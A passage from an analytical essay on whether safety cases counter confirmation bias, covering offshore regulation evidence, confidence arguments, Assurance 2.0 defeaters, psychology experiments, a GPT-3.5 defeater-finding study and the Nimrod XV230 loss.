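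Judging from the figures, the two reviewers agreed on only 8 of the 45 fallacies. Part of the disagreement is an artefact, because one reviewer stopped marking a recurring bad inference while the other marked it every time. But they also disagreed about the whole-airspace case, where one found 10 fallacies and the other found 8, with 4 in common, making 14 in total. If they had searched independently and every fallacy had been equally easy to see, the best estimate of the true total would be 10 × 8 / 4 = 20, so both would have missed about six. The assumptions are rough and the numbers small. Still, two people who knew they were looking for bad arguments probably overlooked some in a two-page text, and most safety cases are far longer.

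Some practitioners worry about bias. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine of the 45 people they invited. The nine had 6 to 25 years of experience and included software developers, safety analysts, academic researchers and two assessors from an American certifying agency. Some thought it dangerous that a manufacturer could overlook or omit aspects of safety. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a risk of "confirmation bias and/or conflicts of interest", which combines honest error with self-interest. In a follow-up survey, the participants rated this problem as at least moderately important on average, but below five others, including the difficulty of navigating a large safety case.

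Three of the nine, including both software developers, also said that writing a safety case made people think about safety more rigorously. A safety analyst described writing down an argument, noticing that it rested on an assumption, and wondering whether there was any evidence for it. If this experience is typical, arguing that a system is safe sometimes leads engineers to gaps they would otherwise have missed. The interviews show that practitioners have had both experiences, but not which is more common.

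*Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, which supports the use of safety cases, associates the bias with those that people treat as paperwork and write after the fact. The Nimrod safety case fits this description, and Haddon-Cave (2017) names "prior assumptions of safety" among its regime's failings, though he also names outsourcing, excessive length and a lack of input from operators. If this view is right, engineers who start a safety case early should miss fewer hazards. That would be worth testing, because the remedy would then be to start earlier.

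### Evidence that safety cases help people find hazards

The best-known opposing evidence is the 2003 Vectra review, a literature survey for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). It credited the offshore rules with better hazard identification. According to the passages Wilkinson quotes, views on whether the rules improved safety culture were mixed but generally positive, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost.

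This counts against a strong version of Leveson's argument, in which asking for a safety case makes people worse at finding hazards than they were before. It doesn't count much against her preference for a direct search for hazards, because companies that had never examined their operations systematically would probably have found new hazards under any rule that forced them to start. Vectra did not make the relevant comparison, which is with a company that has to carry out the same hazard analysis without writing an argument for safety.

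For HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies that had to produce safety cases. Most managers thought the rules had improved the industry's approach to safety, and one said they "forced us to go back to first principles". The researchers also collected questionnaires from 1,102 offshore workers, 72% of whom said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that somebody was managing or reducing the risks. This confidence is not evidence of safety, because if Leveson is right, workers on a dangerous platform with a persuasive safety case would feel more confident too.

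HSE also examined 13 safety cases that estimated the risk before and after planned improvements. Together, the estimates fell from 4 expected deaths a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%, most of it on three old platforms. The companies produced these estimates themselves, so there is reason to doubt the second figure. The first is harder to dismiss, because authors who could see only the evidence in their favour would be unlikely to tell their regulator that 13 installations would kill four people a year without changes. However, admitting a high initial risk is less embarrassing when the same document promises to reduce it.

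The evaluation also contains some of the best evidence on reviewers. By the end of March 1995, HSE's assessors had sent companies 13 notes about problems they had to resolve before HSE would accept the safety case, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. In a limited sample of the notes, about 40% concerned hazard analysis and risk assessment. Companies responded by installing or modifying equipment, looking for hazards more rigorously and improving the fire protection of escape routes. The assessors clearly did not just adopt the authors' point of view. Each note also records something HSE thought an author had got wrong or left out. But nobody counted the problems the assessors missed, and HSE had an interest in a good result because it was evaluating its own rules.

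### Why accident rates cannot settle the matter

Major accidents are too rare for accident counts to replace psychological evidence. If an industry averaged one major accident every ten years and a new regime halved that rate, the chance of a decade without one would rise from about 37% to about 61%. An accident-free decade would therefore multiply the odds that the regime works by only about 1.65 (0.61 / 0.37).

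Waiting longer helps only to a limited extent. Thirty years without an accident would be good evidence that the rate had fallen, because there would be only a 5% chance of this at the old rate. But if the regime had halved the rate, the chance would still be only 22%, so an effective regime would usually fail this test. Researchers can't count minor injuries instead because, as Wilkinson points out, the rate at which workers lose time to injuries does not track the risk of a fire or explosion.

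The other difficulty is that many things changed in the North Sea at once. The Piper Alpha disaster frightened companies into modifying their platforms, and in 1989 the government required emergency valves on pipelines. Of the 21 companies in the 1995 evaluation, nine said the safety case rules had directly influenced their safety management systems, while another ten said the main influence was Lord Cullen's report on the disaster. Some companies probably acted before the rules existed because they knew from the report what was coming. A researcher who compared accident rates before and after the rules took effect would therefore count some of the rules' benefits in the earlier period.

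HSE ran into this problem again when it studied verification, the system of independent checks that replaced certificates of fitness for offshore installations. The researchers tried to estimate what would have happened if the certificates had continued. HSE reports that they had too little cost data and could not separate the effects of verification from those of other changes, so they interviewed people instead. A later HSE review concluded that the safety case regime was still considered the most effective way to regulate offshore installations. It drew on HSE's own data and on surveys and workshops with companies, safety representatives and regulators. The people consulted know the industry well, but most have worked under one regime and can only imagine the alternatives.

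### What reviews of the research have found

NASA paid for two reviews of assurance cases, including safety cases. In *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation*, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve examples from a range of industries and the methods for evaluating such cases. In 2017 they asked what it would mean for assurance cases to "work" and extracted seven claims that people make for them, including that such cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone. If well established, this claim would be a good answer to Leveson, since a biased author should produce a less comprehensive analysis. But Habli and colleagues point out that little of the literature behind the 2017 review is systematic and empirical.

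Graydon (2020), in *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, turned claims about the benefits of safety cases into narrower hypotheses about whether one form of argument benefits a particular person more than an alternative does. Habli and colleagues think these hypotheses leave out the type of system and the setting, which may matter more than the form of the argument. They sketch a study that would compare a safety case for aircraft software with a detailed hazard log and with the records that an aviation software standard requires. Researchers would assess whether the safety case helped engineers understand the hazards better, then count software-related safety events over five years. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for a familiar braking system but reduce such events for an aircraft that taxis by itself. Even if somebody measured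 the average effect of safety cases, it might therefore be a poor guide to their effect on a new kind of system.

It would be unfair to reject safety cases for lacking evidence that they work, since alternatives such as prescriptive standards lack it too. Habli and colleagues note that nobody has established whether most safety activities are effective, because effectiveness is so hard to measure. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, write that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, even though aviation software has a good safety record.

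### How well the evidence supports each premise

Leveson claims that someone can always produce an argument that a system is safe, which is too strong if the argument has to persuade a competent regulator. The Nimrod aircraft had an accepted safety case even though it was unsafe, but HSE's assessors rejected some offshore safety cases until the companies had resolved serious problems. Nobody has measured how often reviewers accept safety cases for unsafe systems.

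The general claim that people favour evidence for a goal they have set themselves is well supported, and engineers are probably no exception. The evidence that this bias makes safety case authors miss hazards is much weaker, consisting mainly of fallacies with several possible causes, the worries of a few practitioners and some notorious failures. The effect is probably real, but it could be small where the rules also require a thorough hazard analysis, as they did offshore.

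There is good reason to believe that reviewers miss a lot, especially what the author left out. It is much less clear that they miss it because they have adopted the author's bias, and HSE's hundreds of objections show that a determined regulator can resist that bias at least sometimes. A regulator can ask authors to look for evidence against their own claims without first settling whether another form of approval would work better, and doing so costs far less than replacing the regime.

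## How recording deficits is meant to counter the bias, and whether it does

Since 2011, safety engineers have published several methods for making authors look for weaknesses in their own safety cases. Hawkins and colleagues published an early one in the same year as Leveson's working paper. They had noticed that authors mixed the reasons a system is safe with the reasons for trusting those reasons, and that the combined argument often grew so long that its weak points were easy to overlook. The method's main aim was clarity, and any check on bias was a side effect.

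### Two arguments instead of one

Their remedy is to write two arguments, a safety argument and a separate confidence argument. Every claim in the safety argument must be about the system and help explain how the design controls a hazard. The pump company may claim in it that the software stops the motor once the set dose has gone in, but not that its testers were well trained. The claim about testers belongs in the confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust the safety argument.

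To connect the two, the author goes through the safety argument and marks each place where the reader has to take something on trust. Hawkins and colleagues call these assurance claim points and draw them as small black rectangles on the lines of the diagram. The author puts one wherever narrower claims support a broader claim, because she is asserting that the narrower claims are enough. She also marks any background information the argument relies on, such as a list of hazards, and any link between a claim and its evidence.

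At each point she then writes a piece of the confidence argument, aimed at a sceptical reader. She gives her grounds for believing the assertion, lists the assurance deficits that remain, and explains why they are too small to cause concern.

If a deficit is too large, the company has four ways to reduce it. For the possible endless loop in the pump's software, it could change the design by adding a separate circuit that cuts power to the motor when flow readings stop. It could restrict how hospitals use the pump, for example to drugs that do little harm in excess. It could also add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, or test the software more thoroughly. The circuit and the restriction would protect patients even if the loop exists, whereas the added evidence and testing would only help the company find out whether it does.

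A company could gather evidence forever, so at some point the author has to leave the remaining deficits unresolved. Hawkins and colleagues allow this if the cost of dealing with a deficit is out of proportion to the risk. The author can argue that evidence against the claim is unlikely to exist, or that the rest of the safety case would still be strong enough if it did exist.

Recording deficits could plausibly help the engineer who spent her time looking for reasons to trust the test log. She now has to write down what the log doesn't cover, and an entry such as "nobody has checked what happens when a sensor fails" might well prompt her to run that test.

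However, the confidence argument also has a conclusion that its author knows in advance. The template ends with the claim that the remaining deficits are acceptable, so an engineer who wanted to show that the pump was safe now has to show that her doubts about it don't matter. If people favour evidence for a goal they have set themselves, they will presumably do so here too.

The worked example in the 2011 paper, an insulin pump, shows how easily this can happen. One of the deficits is that patients might alter the pump, so that the design document no longer describes it. Hawkins and colleagues dismiss this partly because patients are generally responsible and nobody has reported any tampering. But a lack of reports means little unless somebody would have noticed and reported tampering. The paper also gives a better reason, which is that the pump's own checks would probably detect the change.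 Hawkins and colleagues were illustrating a format, so the example is weak evidence of how they would treat a real pump, but a hurried author could easily stop at the first reason.

The only evidence offered for the method was "preliminary experience", which suggested that separating the arguments made them clearer and the safety argument shorter. That evidence didn't cover whether people writing safety cases found more problems.

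### What 10,000 hours without a failure can show

For the invented infusion pump, the most important assurance claim point is the link between the test log and the claim that software causes a dangerous overdose less than once in a million hours. The obvious deficit is that the company hasn't tested for long enough, and the shortfall is easy to calculate.

Suppose that overdoses happen independently of each other at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean log would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

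e^(−λ × 10,000) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3.0 / 10,000.

So the log is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 dangerous overdoses in 10,000 hours, which is 300 times the target. To bring the bound down to one per million hours, the company would need about 3 million hours without an overdose. That would take 100 pumps running day and night almost three and a half years. A single overdose in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

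| True rate of dangerous overdoses | Chance of a clean log after 10,000 hours | Chance of a clean log after 3 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million hours | 99.9% | 74% |
| 1 in 1 million hours (the target) | 99% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 90% | almost zero |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 37% | almost zero |

A pump ten times worse than the target would still have had a 90% chance of producing the company's log. The longer test would expose such a pump, but a pump that only just met the target would almost always fail it too. The longer test is worth attempting only if the pump is probably much better than the target.

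More testing would at least reduce this deficit. It would do nothing about two of the earlier defeaters, the steady rate in the tests and the outdated software. If the software fails only when a nurse changes the rate, 3 million steady hours will never reveal it. Two more deficits would also remain, however long the tests went on:

- The test rig takes its figure for the delivered dose from the pump's own flow sensor. When the sensor dies, the rig records no dose, so the log stays clean while the drug keeps flowing.
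- When a pump froze, some testers restarted it and opened a new log, because nobody had told them to count a freeze as a failure. This is why a few of the logs end early.

The dead sensor is a problem with the test oracle, the means of judging whether a test has passed. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) works through a similar example, in which random tests support a claim about reliability. It distinguishes uncertainty due to the limited number of tests from uncertainty about whether the tests were sound. Only the first kind shrinks as tests accumulate. If there is a 10% chance that a faulty oracle makes the log worthless, that chance will still be 10% after 30 million clean hours.

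A list of deficits therefore helps managers decide what to do next. The company's managers might have seen the shortfall of 2.99 million hours and bought another hundred pumps to test. The list shows that they should first weigh the fluid that comes out, vary the rate and pull out a few sensors, which would take about a week in total.

### Defeaters and counter-cases in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 partly as a defence against confirmation bias, which they consider a natural concern when people build a case to support a system. They think competent outside reviewers are a good defence but usually arrive late and only from time to time. Their own measures are meant to work throughout the writing of the case.

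One of these applies to single pieces of evidence the question that the earlier arithmetic applied to whole safety cases. The author has to ask how likely the same test result would have been if her claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest comparing the two likelihoods with a measure named after the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim:

(P(evidence if the claim is true) − P(evidence if it is false)) / (the sum of the two).

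The measure runs from −1 to 1, and evidence that scores near zero is worthless. If the claim is that the pump meets its target and the alternative is that it is ten times worse, the clean log scores (0.99 − 0.90) / (0.99 + 0.90), or about 0.05. Against the alternative that the pump is a hundred times worse, the log scores about 0.46. So the log is fairly good evidence that the pump isn't a hundred times worse than its target, but almost no evidence that it meets the target. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend putting numbers on this, and think an informal judgement of "low" or "high" already helps.

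The same question can expose a badly worded claim. In one example, an analyst reports that a system "passed N tests". An unreliable system would eventually do this too, if its failures didn't count. The analyst therefore has to claim that the system passed N tests in succession and that nobody observed any other failures. The pump company would have to change its claim in the same way and then explain the logs that end early.

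They also want authors to write out whatever is missing from each step of the argument. The company may argue that the pump is safe because it has controlled every hazard on its list. This follows only if the list is complete, so the claim that it is complete also needs support. An author who can't yet support that claim inserts a placeholder to mark the missing premise.

Finally, authors have to search for defeaters as systematically as engineers search for hazards, and record what they find. They may stop when they have dealt with every doubt they know of and are confident that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes a prototype software tool, Clarissa, in which an unanswered defeater automatically makes the claim it attacks count as unsupported, along with every broader claim that depends on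 it. One unanswered question about the flow sensor then leaves the claim "the pump is safe" unsupported. To restore support, the author must refute the defeater, change the pump or the argument, or openly accept the defeater as a residual doubt.

This is stricter than the 2011 method, where a deficit can appear in the confidence argument without visibly affecting the safety argument. But accepting a doubt as residual still takes judgement. When assessors decide whether the case is sound, they ignore residual doubts because somebody has already judged them insignificant. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest leaving this judgement, and the threshold for it, to expert review for now.

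They also point out that many insignificant doubts can add up to a significant one. In their example, an automated software checker raises many alarms, and people have to decide which are false. Each wrong decision might leave a bug that almost never matters, but together the bugs could cause failures unacceptably often. For the pump, 40 residual doubts, each with a 0.5% chance of undermining the claim, could add up to a 20% chance that it is wrong. An author who defends her deficits one at a time, as the 2011 template encourages, might never notice this. But Hawkins and colleagues also ask for an overall confidence argument, in which the author checks whether several lines of argument share a deficit.

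Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve proposals for converting a list of doubts into a single figure for confidence, which would help if it could be done reliably. They found that nine could give implausible results. Only two of the twelve came with any empirical assessment, and most of the others rested on an example in which the answer looked reasonable. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should yet recommend such techniques as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service.

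Assurance 2.0 includes the idea of a counter-case, an argument that the system is *unsafe*. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a different team could write it. That team would have an easier task than the team writing the safety case, because it would need only one strong defeater.

A counter-case by another team addresses confirmation bias more fully than a list of one's own deficits. An engineer who needs a pump to ship by the end of the quarter can fill the list with minor doubts, but a colleague whose job is to show that the pump is dangerous has good reason to find a major one. A counter-case is also close to what Leveson wants, since her example of a successful hazard analysis involved "non-advocate" analysts. However, an independent team may waste effort on objections that have nothing to do with the argument in the safety case. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby still described the usefulness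 of counter-cases as something to evaluate in practice.

### Looking for ways the system may be unsafe

SCSC would go further and redefine the document. Its handbook suggests that an assurance case should argue, without bias, for both the safe and the unsafe characteristics of a system, and compares this to a court hearing a prosecution and a defence before anyone decides. SCSC does not simply adopt Leveson's proposal that certification should try to show that a system is unsafe, because it fears that this would replace a positive bias with a negative one. That fear seems exaggerated when almost everyone involved wants the system to go into service.

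Richard Hawkins, who led the work on the 2011 method, turned the idea into a procedure in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*. The people writing a safety case start with one level of the argument and treat it as a proposal. Before they move down to the next, more detailed level, they must challenge every part of the proposal themselves, decide how to answer each challenge, and make the necessary changes. Independent reviewers also look for challenges at suitable points, and the writers keep watching for new ones once the system is in use.

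The company is allowed to answer a challenge in five ways: show that the challenge is mistaken, change the system or the argument, write a confidence argument, make a commitment about how people will operate the system, or arrange to monitor for the problem in service. The last two are useful because some doubts can't be settled before launch. For example, the company can't yet know whether nurses will follow the user's guide, but it can promise training and audits and make its safety case depend on them.

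The main improvement over the 2011 method is that the top level of the pump's argument is challenged earlier, while the company can still add a valve and before anyone has spent a year defending a design without one. Hawkins also has the developers challenge the argument first, because he thinks that leaving all criticism to reviewers encourages developers to concentrate on the positive.

His example is an insulin infusion pump whose hazard log lists dangerously low blood sugar, dangerously high blood sugar and infection. The developers raise the challenge that the log may be incomplete. They also find specific evidence that it is, because earlier pumps have caused allergic reactions to their materials. They add this hazard to the log and to the argument. They answer the general worry about completeness with a confidence argument about how the log was compiled and reviewed by qualified people,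 and with a system for reporting new hazards that appear while the pump is in use.

The process works in this example, but it misses a hazard. The insulin pump in the 2011 paper had five hazards, including allergic reactions and electric shock. Electric shock is missing from the 2025 log, even after the developers have challenged the log, found the missing allergy and argued that their process was thorough. The example is deliberately simple, so this isn't a mistake about a real pump, but it shows how a team can write down "our hazard log may be incomplete", answer it with a respectable argument, and still have an incomplete log. Such a general doubt doesn't help anyone identify which hazard to add. Somebody noticed the missing allergy because they knew about other pumps, and the developers would have found the shock in the same way, by comparing their list with an older one.

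Hawkins thinks authors should record the challenges they have answered, partly to show readers that they have actively countered confirmation bias. But the record shows only that they answered the challenges they thought of. He leaves tests of the method on more complex examples, and by independent authors, to future work.

Some engineers already work roughly this way. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. Looking for defeaters was among the most common ways of gaining confidence, along with peer review and checklists. The interviewees also mentioned obstacles, including extra work, poor guidance and subjective results. Diemert and colleagues recruited them through their own professional networks, so users of defeaters may be over-represented. The study also didn't test whether the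 practitioners' confidence was justified.

### Experiments on considering the opposite

Psychologists have tested the idea behind these methods more directly than engineers have. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the 1979 experiment on the death penalty with new instructions. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The students told to be unbiased still favoured the study that agreed with them. Considering the opposite corrected the bias much better, and did so again in a second experiment, in which students tested a hypothesis about somebody's personality.

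If this carries over to safety cases, a warning about bias at the front of a handbook will do little, and asking a specific question about each piece of evidence is more likely to help. For example, the pump engineer could ask herself whether she would have called the steady-rate tests realistic if they had produced an overdose. She might well have objected that no nurse uses a pump that way.

Writing down a single doubt can also help. In 1980, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people general knowledge questions and had them state how sure they were. People judged their own accuracy better if they first wrote down a reason why their answer might be wrong, but not if they wrote down a reason why it was right. Of these experiments, this one is the most like recording a deficit, although a quiz answer is much simpler than a claim about a pump.

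Another technique is the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. Its advocates often cite a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, who found that people produce more reasons for an event when they treat it as certain. The study is weaker support than it sounds, because people may produce more reasons without producing better ones. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins found that a premortem on a flu epidemic plan reduced people's confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did, but this is an improvement only if they were overconfident to begin with.

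Asking for too many doubts may backfire. In a 2002 study of hindsight bias, the feeling that a past outcome was bound to happen, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to list ways a historical conflict could have ended differently. People who listed ten alternatives showed more hindsight bias than those who listed two, apparently because they struggled to think of ten and took the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were far-fetched. A safety case template with 15 blank rows under every claim could have the same effect if an engineer runs out of ideas after the fourth row and concludes that the claim must be sound.

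These experiments make it likely that a well-designed search for contrary evidence reduces honest bias. They provide much less evidence about an engineer whose bonus depends on the launch, and none about one engaged in selective advocacy, who already knows the contrary evidence. To measure the benefit for safety cases, researchers could add a third group to the trial with 20 planted faults and ask it to argue that the pump is safe while recording every deficit it notices.

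### Language models as finders of defeaters

A language model could take over some of the search. It has no career stake in the launch, although it may still reproduce its users' assumptions if the claims it receives contain them. Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, tested the idea with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old. They used two assurance cases for which human analysts had already written defeaters. One covered the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from its own particle beams, with 61 claims and 103 defeaters. The other was part of a case for a small drone's battery, with 6 claims and 20 defeaters.

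The model received one claim at a time and was told to act as an expert safety analyst, with no examples or information about the system. Two researchers independently compared its answers with the human defeaters. In both cases, the model fully matched more than half of them and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 of the 123, or about 14%.

The model tended to miss defeaters that involved questioning an unstated assumption. One claim about the collider was that the system would keep permitting the beam unless it lost a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one could give a false indication. The model missed this defeater. Strigini's survey suggests that human experts share this weakness.

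For the drone, Gohar and Lutz also asked the model for further defeaters and got five reasonable ones that the analysts had overlooked. In one, something outside the drone forces it to keep dodging and use up its battery. The model gave the example of attacking birds, which drones do encounter.

The results measure how many known defeaters the model found, but not how many useless ones an engineer would have had to read. Gohar and Lutz mention that some suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, such as budget problems. A model that produced 200 objections to every claim could match nearly all the human ones and still be of little use. The known defeaters were also only the ones people had thought of, so a match rate of 86% doesn't mean the model would find 86% of the real flaws. Models have improved so much since GPT-3.5 that its failures are a poor guide to what current ones would miss.

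Even with a much better model, somebody would still have to decide which objections to take seriously. If the author decides alone, her bias can return when she sorts the list. It would be safer to send the unsorted list to the reviewer as well.

### Which gaps authors choose to record

Authors also choose which parts of their argument to examine. Hawkins and colleagues concede that in a large safety case it may be impractical to write a confidence argument for every assertion, and they advise authors to prioritize the arguments behind the most important reductions in risk. This is sensible, but an author who has misjudged a hazard as minor will give it low priority, and the method won't correct her mistake.

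Authors can also fill the list with harmless gaps. One of the deficits in the 2011 example is that a commercial word processor might have corrupted the design document. This is a genuine deficit with a good answer, because testing the finished pump would reveal a serious error in the document. But a pump company could list many deficits like it, answer them all and appear very thorough. Under Hawkins's 2025 process, authors are meant to concentrate on significant challenges, which should discourage this. But they may also decide that a level of the argument has no significant challenges, and an author who wants to finish early can decide that at every level.

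The temptation grows if authors get credit for the number of doubts they resolve. Diemert and colleagues describe one such measure, the number of resolved defeaters out of the total. A pump with one open question about the flow sensor and nine resolved ones would score 9 out of 10. If the company added 90 trivial questions and resolved them all, the score would rise to 99 out of 100, but the sensor would be no safer. Researchers disagree about whether resolving a defeater should raise confidence or only restore it to where it was before anyone raised the doubt. The second view gives companies less reason to pad the list, but it may be too strict, because a claim that has survived a serious attempt to refute it deserves more trust than one nobody has challenged.

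The length of a list of deficits is a poor guide, so a reader can learn more by asking who searched for them, how long they had, and whether they found anything that forced a design change. A year of challenges that never changed the pump would suggest that either the first design was remarkably good or the challenges were weak.

### When a search for gaps changes the odds

The earlier example with 1,000 invented systems, 100 of them unsafe, shows how much a search could achieve. A persuasive safety case raised the chance of safety there from 90% to only about 91.4%. Now leave persuasiveness aside and suppose that every system has to undergo a search for fatal gaps, meaning gaps serious enough to block approval. The search finds one in 50% of the unsafe systems and, by mistake or because of a real but harmless gap, in 5% of the safe ones. The regulator approves the rest, which amounts to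 855 safe systems and 50 unsafe ones. The chance that an approved system is safe is

855 / (855 + 50) ≈ 94.5%.

The search has halved the number of unsafe systems in service, but it has also rejected 45 safe ones. It does better than the persuasive case because an unsafe system is ten times as likely as a safe one to fail the search.

If biased authors do the search themselves, they may find a fatal gap in only 10% of the unsafe systems. If they still report one in 5% of the safe systems, an approved system would have about a 90.5% chance of being safe, barely higher than with no search. This is the strongest reason to involve a second team or an outside reviewer.

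Now suppose the better search happens and the authors record everything it finds, but the regulator approves all 1,000 systems anyway. Then 900 of the approved systems are safe, and the figure stays at 90%.

The records in this last example are informative. Of the 905 systems with no fatal gap on record, about 94.5% are safe, compared with about 47% of the 95 systems with one. A hospital that read the records could avoid the second group. But if the regulator approves both groups and hospitals buy from both, patients are exactly as safe as they would have been without the search.

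Companies could also use what the search finds to repair their systems. If they successfully repaired the 50 unsafe systems in which it found a fatal gap, the regulator could approve all 1,000 systems, and 950 of them (95%) would be safe. That is a slightly higher share than if the regulator rejected the systems with gaps instead, and no safe system would be rejected.

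## How recorded gaps come to be accepted, and what makes them binding

An organisation can end up acting much like a regulator who approves every system regardless of its recorded gaps, even if nobody decides to ignore a gap. For example, the infusion pump company's waiver let the first 200 pumps ship with a printed warning while the engineers spent three months fixing the software.

### How a waiver becomes a precedent

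An engineer updates the hazard log, changing the status of the dead flow sensor from "open" to "accepted, warning fitted". Nothing is wrong with this so far. In the Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log*, guidance for British defence projects, an evaluated hazard leads either to a recommendation for further action or to formal acceptance. Acceptance needs a justification that the risk is "ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable).

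The next people to open the log see the new status and don't look up the waiver. They take "accepted" to mean that somebody studied the hazard and found it tolerable, when the head of engineering only agreed to put up with it in 200 pumps for three months. Whoever writes the next safety case then claims that the company has acceptably mitigated all identified hazards, and cites the log. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, counted this among the classic traps of safety cases.

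Meanwhile, the pumps run without an accident. If all 200 run day and night for six months, they accumulate 876,000 hours. If a sensor failure causes an overdose once every 5 million hours, there is an 84% chance that the company sees no overdoses in that time. The company applies to sell 2,000 more pumps with the same software, citing the waiver and the clean record. Those pumps would run for about 17.5 million hours in their first year and cause three or four overdoses.

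By this point, the gap has become an argument for approval, because the company has accepted it before and nothing went wrong. This has happened without anyone lying or reassessing whether the gap is acceptable.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave published his inquiry's findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a duct that carried very hot air through the same bay. The manufacturers had created the danger in three stages, fitting the original duct in about 1969, another in about 1979 and the permanent refuelling system in about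 1989.

The safety case was the best opportunity to catch these flaws. BAE Systems, whose predecessors had built the aircraft, carried out the first two phases from 2001. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, BAE's customer, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire hazard at the hot ducts, had both labels, so between 40% and 70% of the hazards had at least one. For many of these hazards, BAE offered only a vague recommendation that somebody should do "further work".

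At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job properly. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. The project team had not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave said the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

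The project team then worked through the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". It had assigned a relatively junior person to manage the safety case without adequate supervision. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but XV230 was still flying almost two years later.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was much less relevant than it sounded, because the permanent refuelling system had been on the aircraft for only about half of that time and the RAF had begun using its Nimrods much more heavily in the late 1990s. The earlier years had also brought warnings. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a 2013 speech to the oil industry, Haddon-Cave described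 fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that had stopped alarming anyone.

People who might have challenged the assumption were either not involved or busy cutting costs. None of the crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Meanwhile, the defence logistics organisation was trying to cut its output costs by 20% over five years, as Haddon-Cave describes in the Nimrod Review's *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*. A former senior RAF officer told him that people who wanted to get ahead had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they had to be on top of their budget.

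### Concealment first, acceptance afterwards

Events up to the Nimrod handover are poor evidence that admitting gaps makes people comfortable with them, because a customer can't get used to gaps it doesn't know about. If Haddon-Cave is right that BAE deliberately withheld the numbers, this was selective advocacy at the meetings, and an honest admission there might have saved the aircraft. But BAE's reports also contained the gaps, and the customer and the adviser could have read them, so a rule that authors must record their gaps would have changed little. Requiring whoever signed the acceptance to write down how many hazards were still open, and which was the worst, would have helped more.

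The project team's later rating of H73 is better evidence of how recorded gaps come to be accepted. By then the team was treating H73 as an outstanding risk, and by rating it "Tolerable" the team officially classed a hazard that nobody had properly assessed as one that needed no urgent attention. Confirmation bias may well have contributed, since a team that already believes an aircraft is safe will find "Tolerable" a natural rating. Inexperience and poor supervision may also have contributed, and Haddon-Cave found plenty of both.

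The case also complicates the claim that arguing for safety makes engineers overlook hazards. Haddon-Cave wrote that the safety case "missed the key dangers", yet somebody had identified H73 and listed it as a hazard before the follow-up failed.

### Keeping the document and changing its name

Haddon-Cave agreed with much of Leveson's diagnosis. One of his twelve complaints about military safety cases was that they argued a platform was safe "rather than examining why hazards might render a platform unsafe", which made them self-fulfilling. In 2017, he added that some had become positively dangerous because they gave people a false sense of security. But Leveson concluded that regulators should not certify systems on the basis of such arguments, while Haddon-Cave wanted the Ministry to keep the concept of the safety case.

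He recommended that the armed services write the documents themselves, with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers, and that each aircraft type have one short case backed by one risk register. He also wanted to rename the documents "Risk Cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* quotes his finding that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss, and infers that safety cases are crucial to safety if people use them effectively. The inference is weak because a careful hazard analysis with no safety argument might also have saved XV230, if somebody had followed up the open hazards. The accident shows that this safety case was bad, which both Leveson and her critics can accept.

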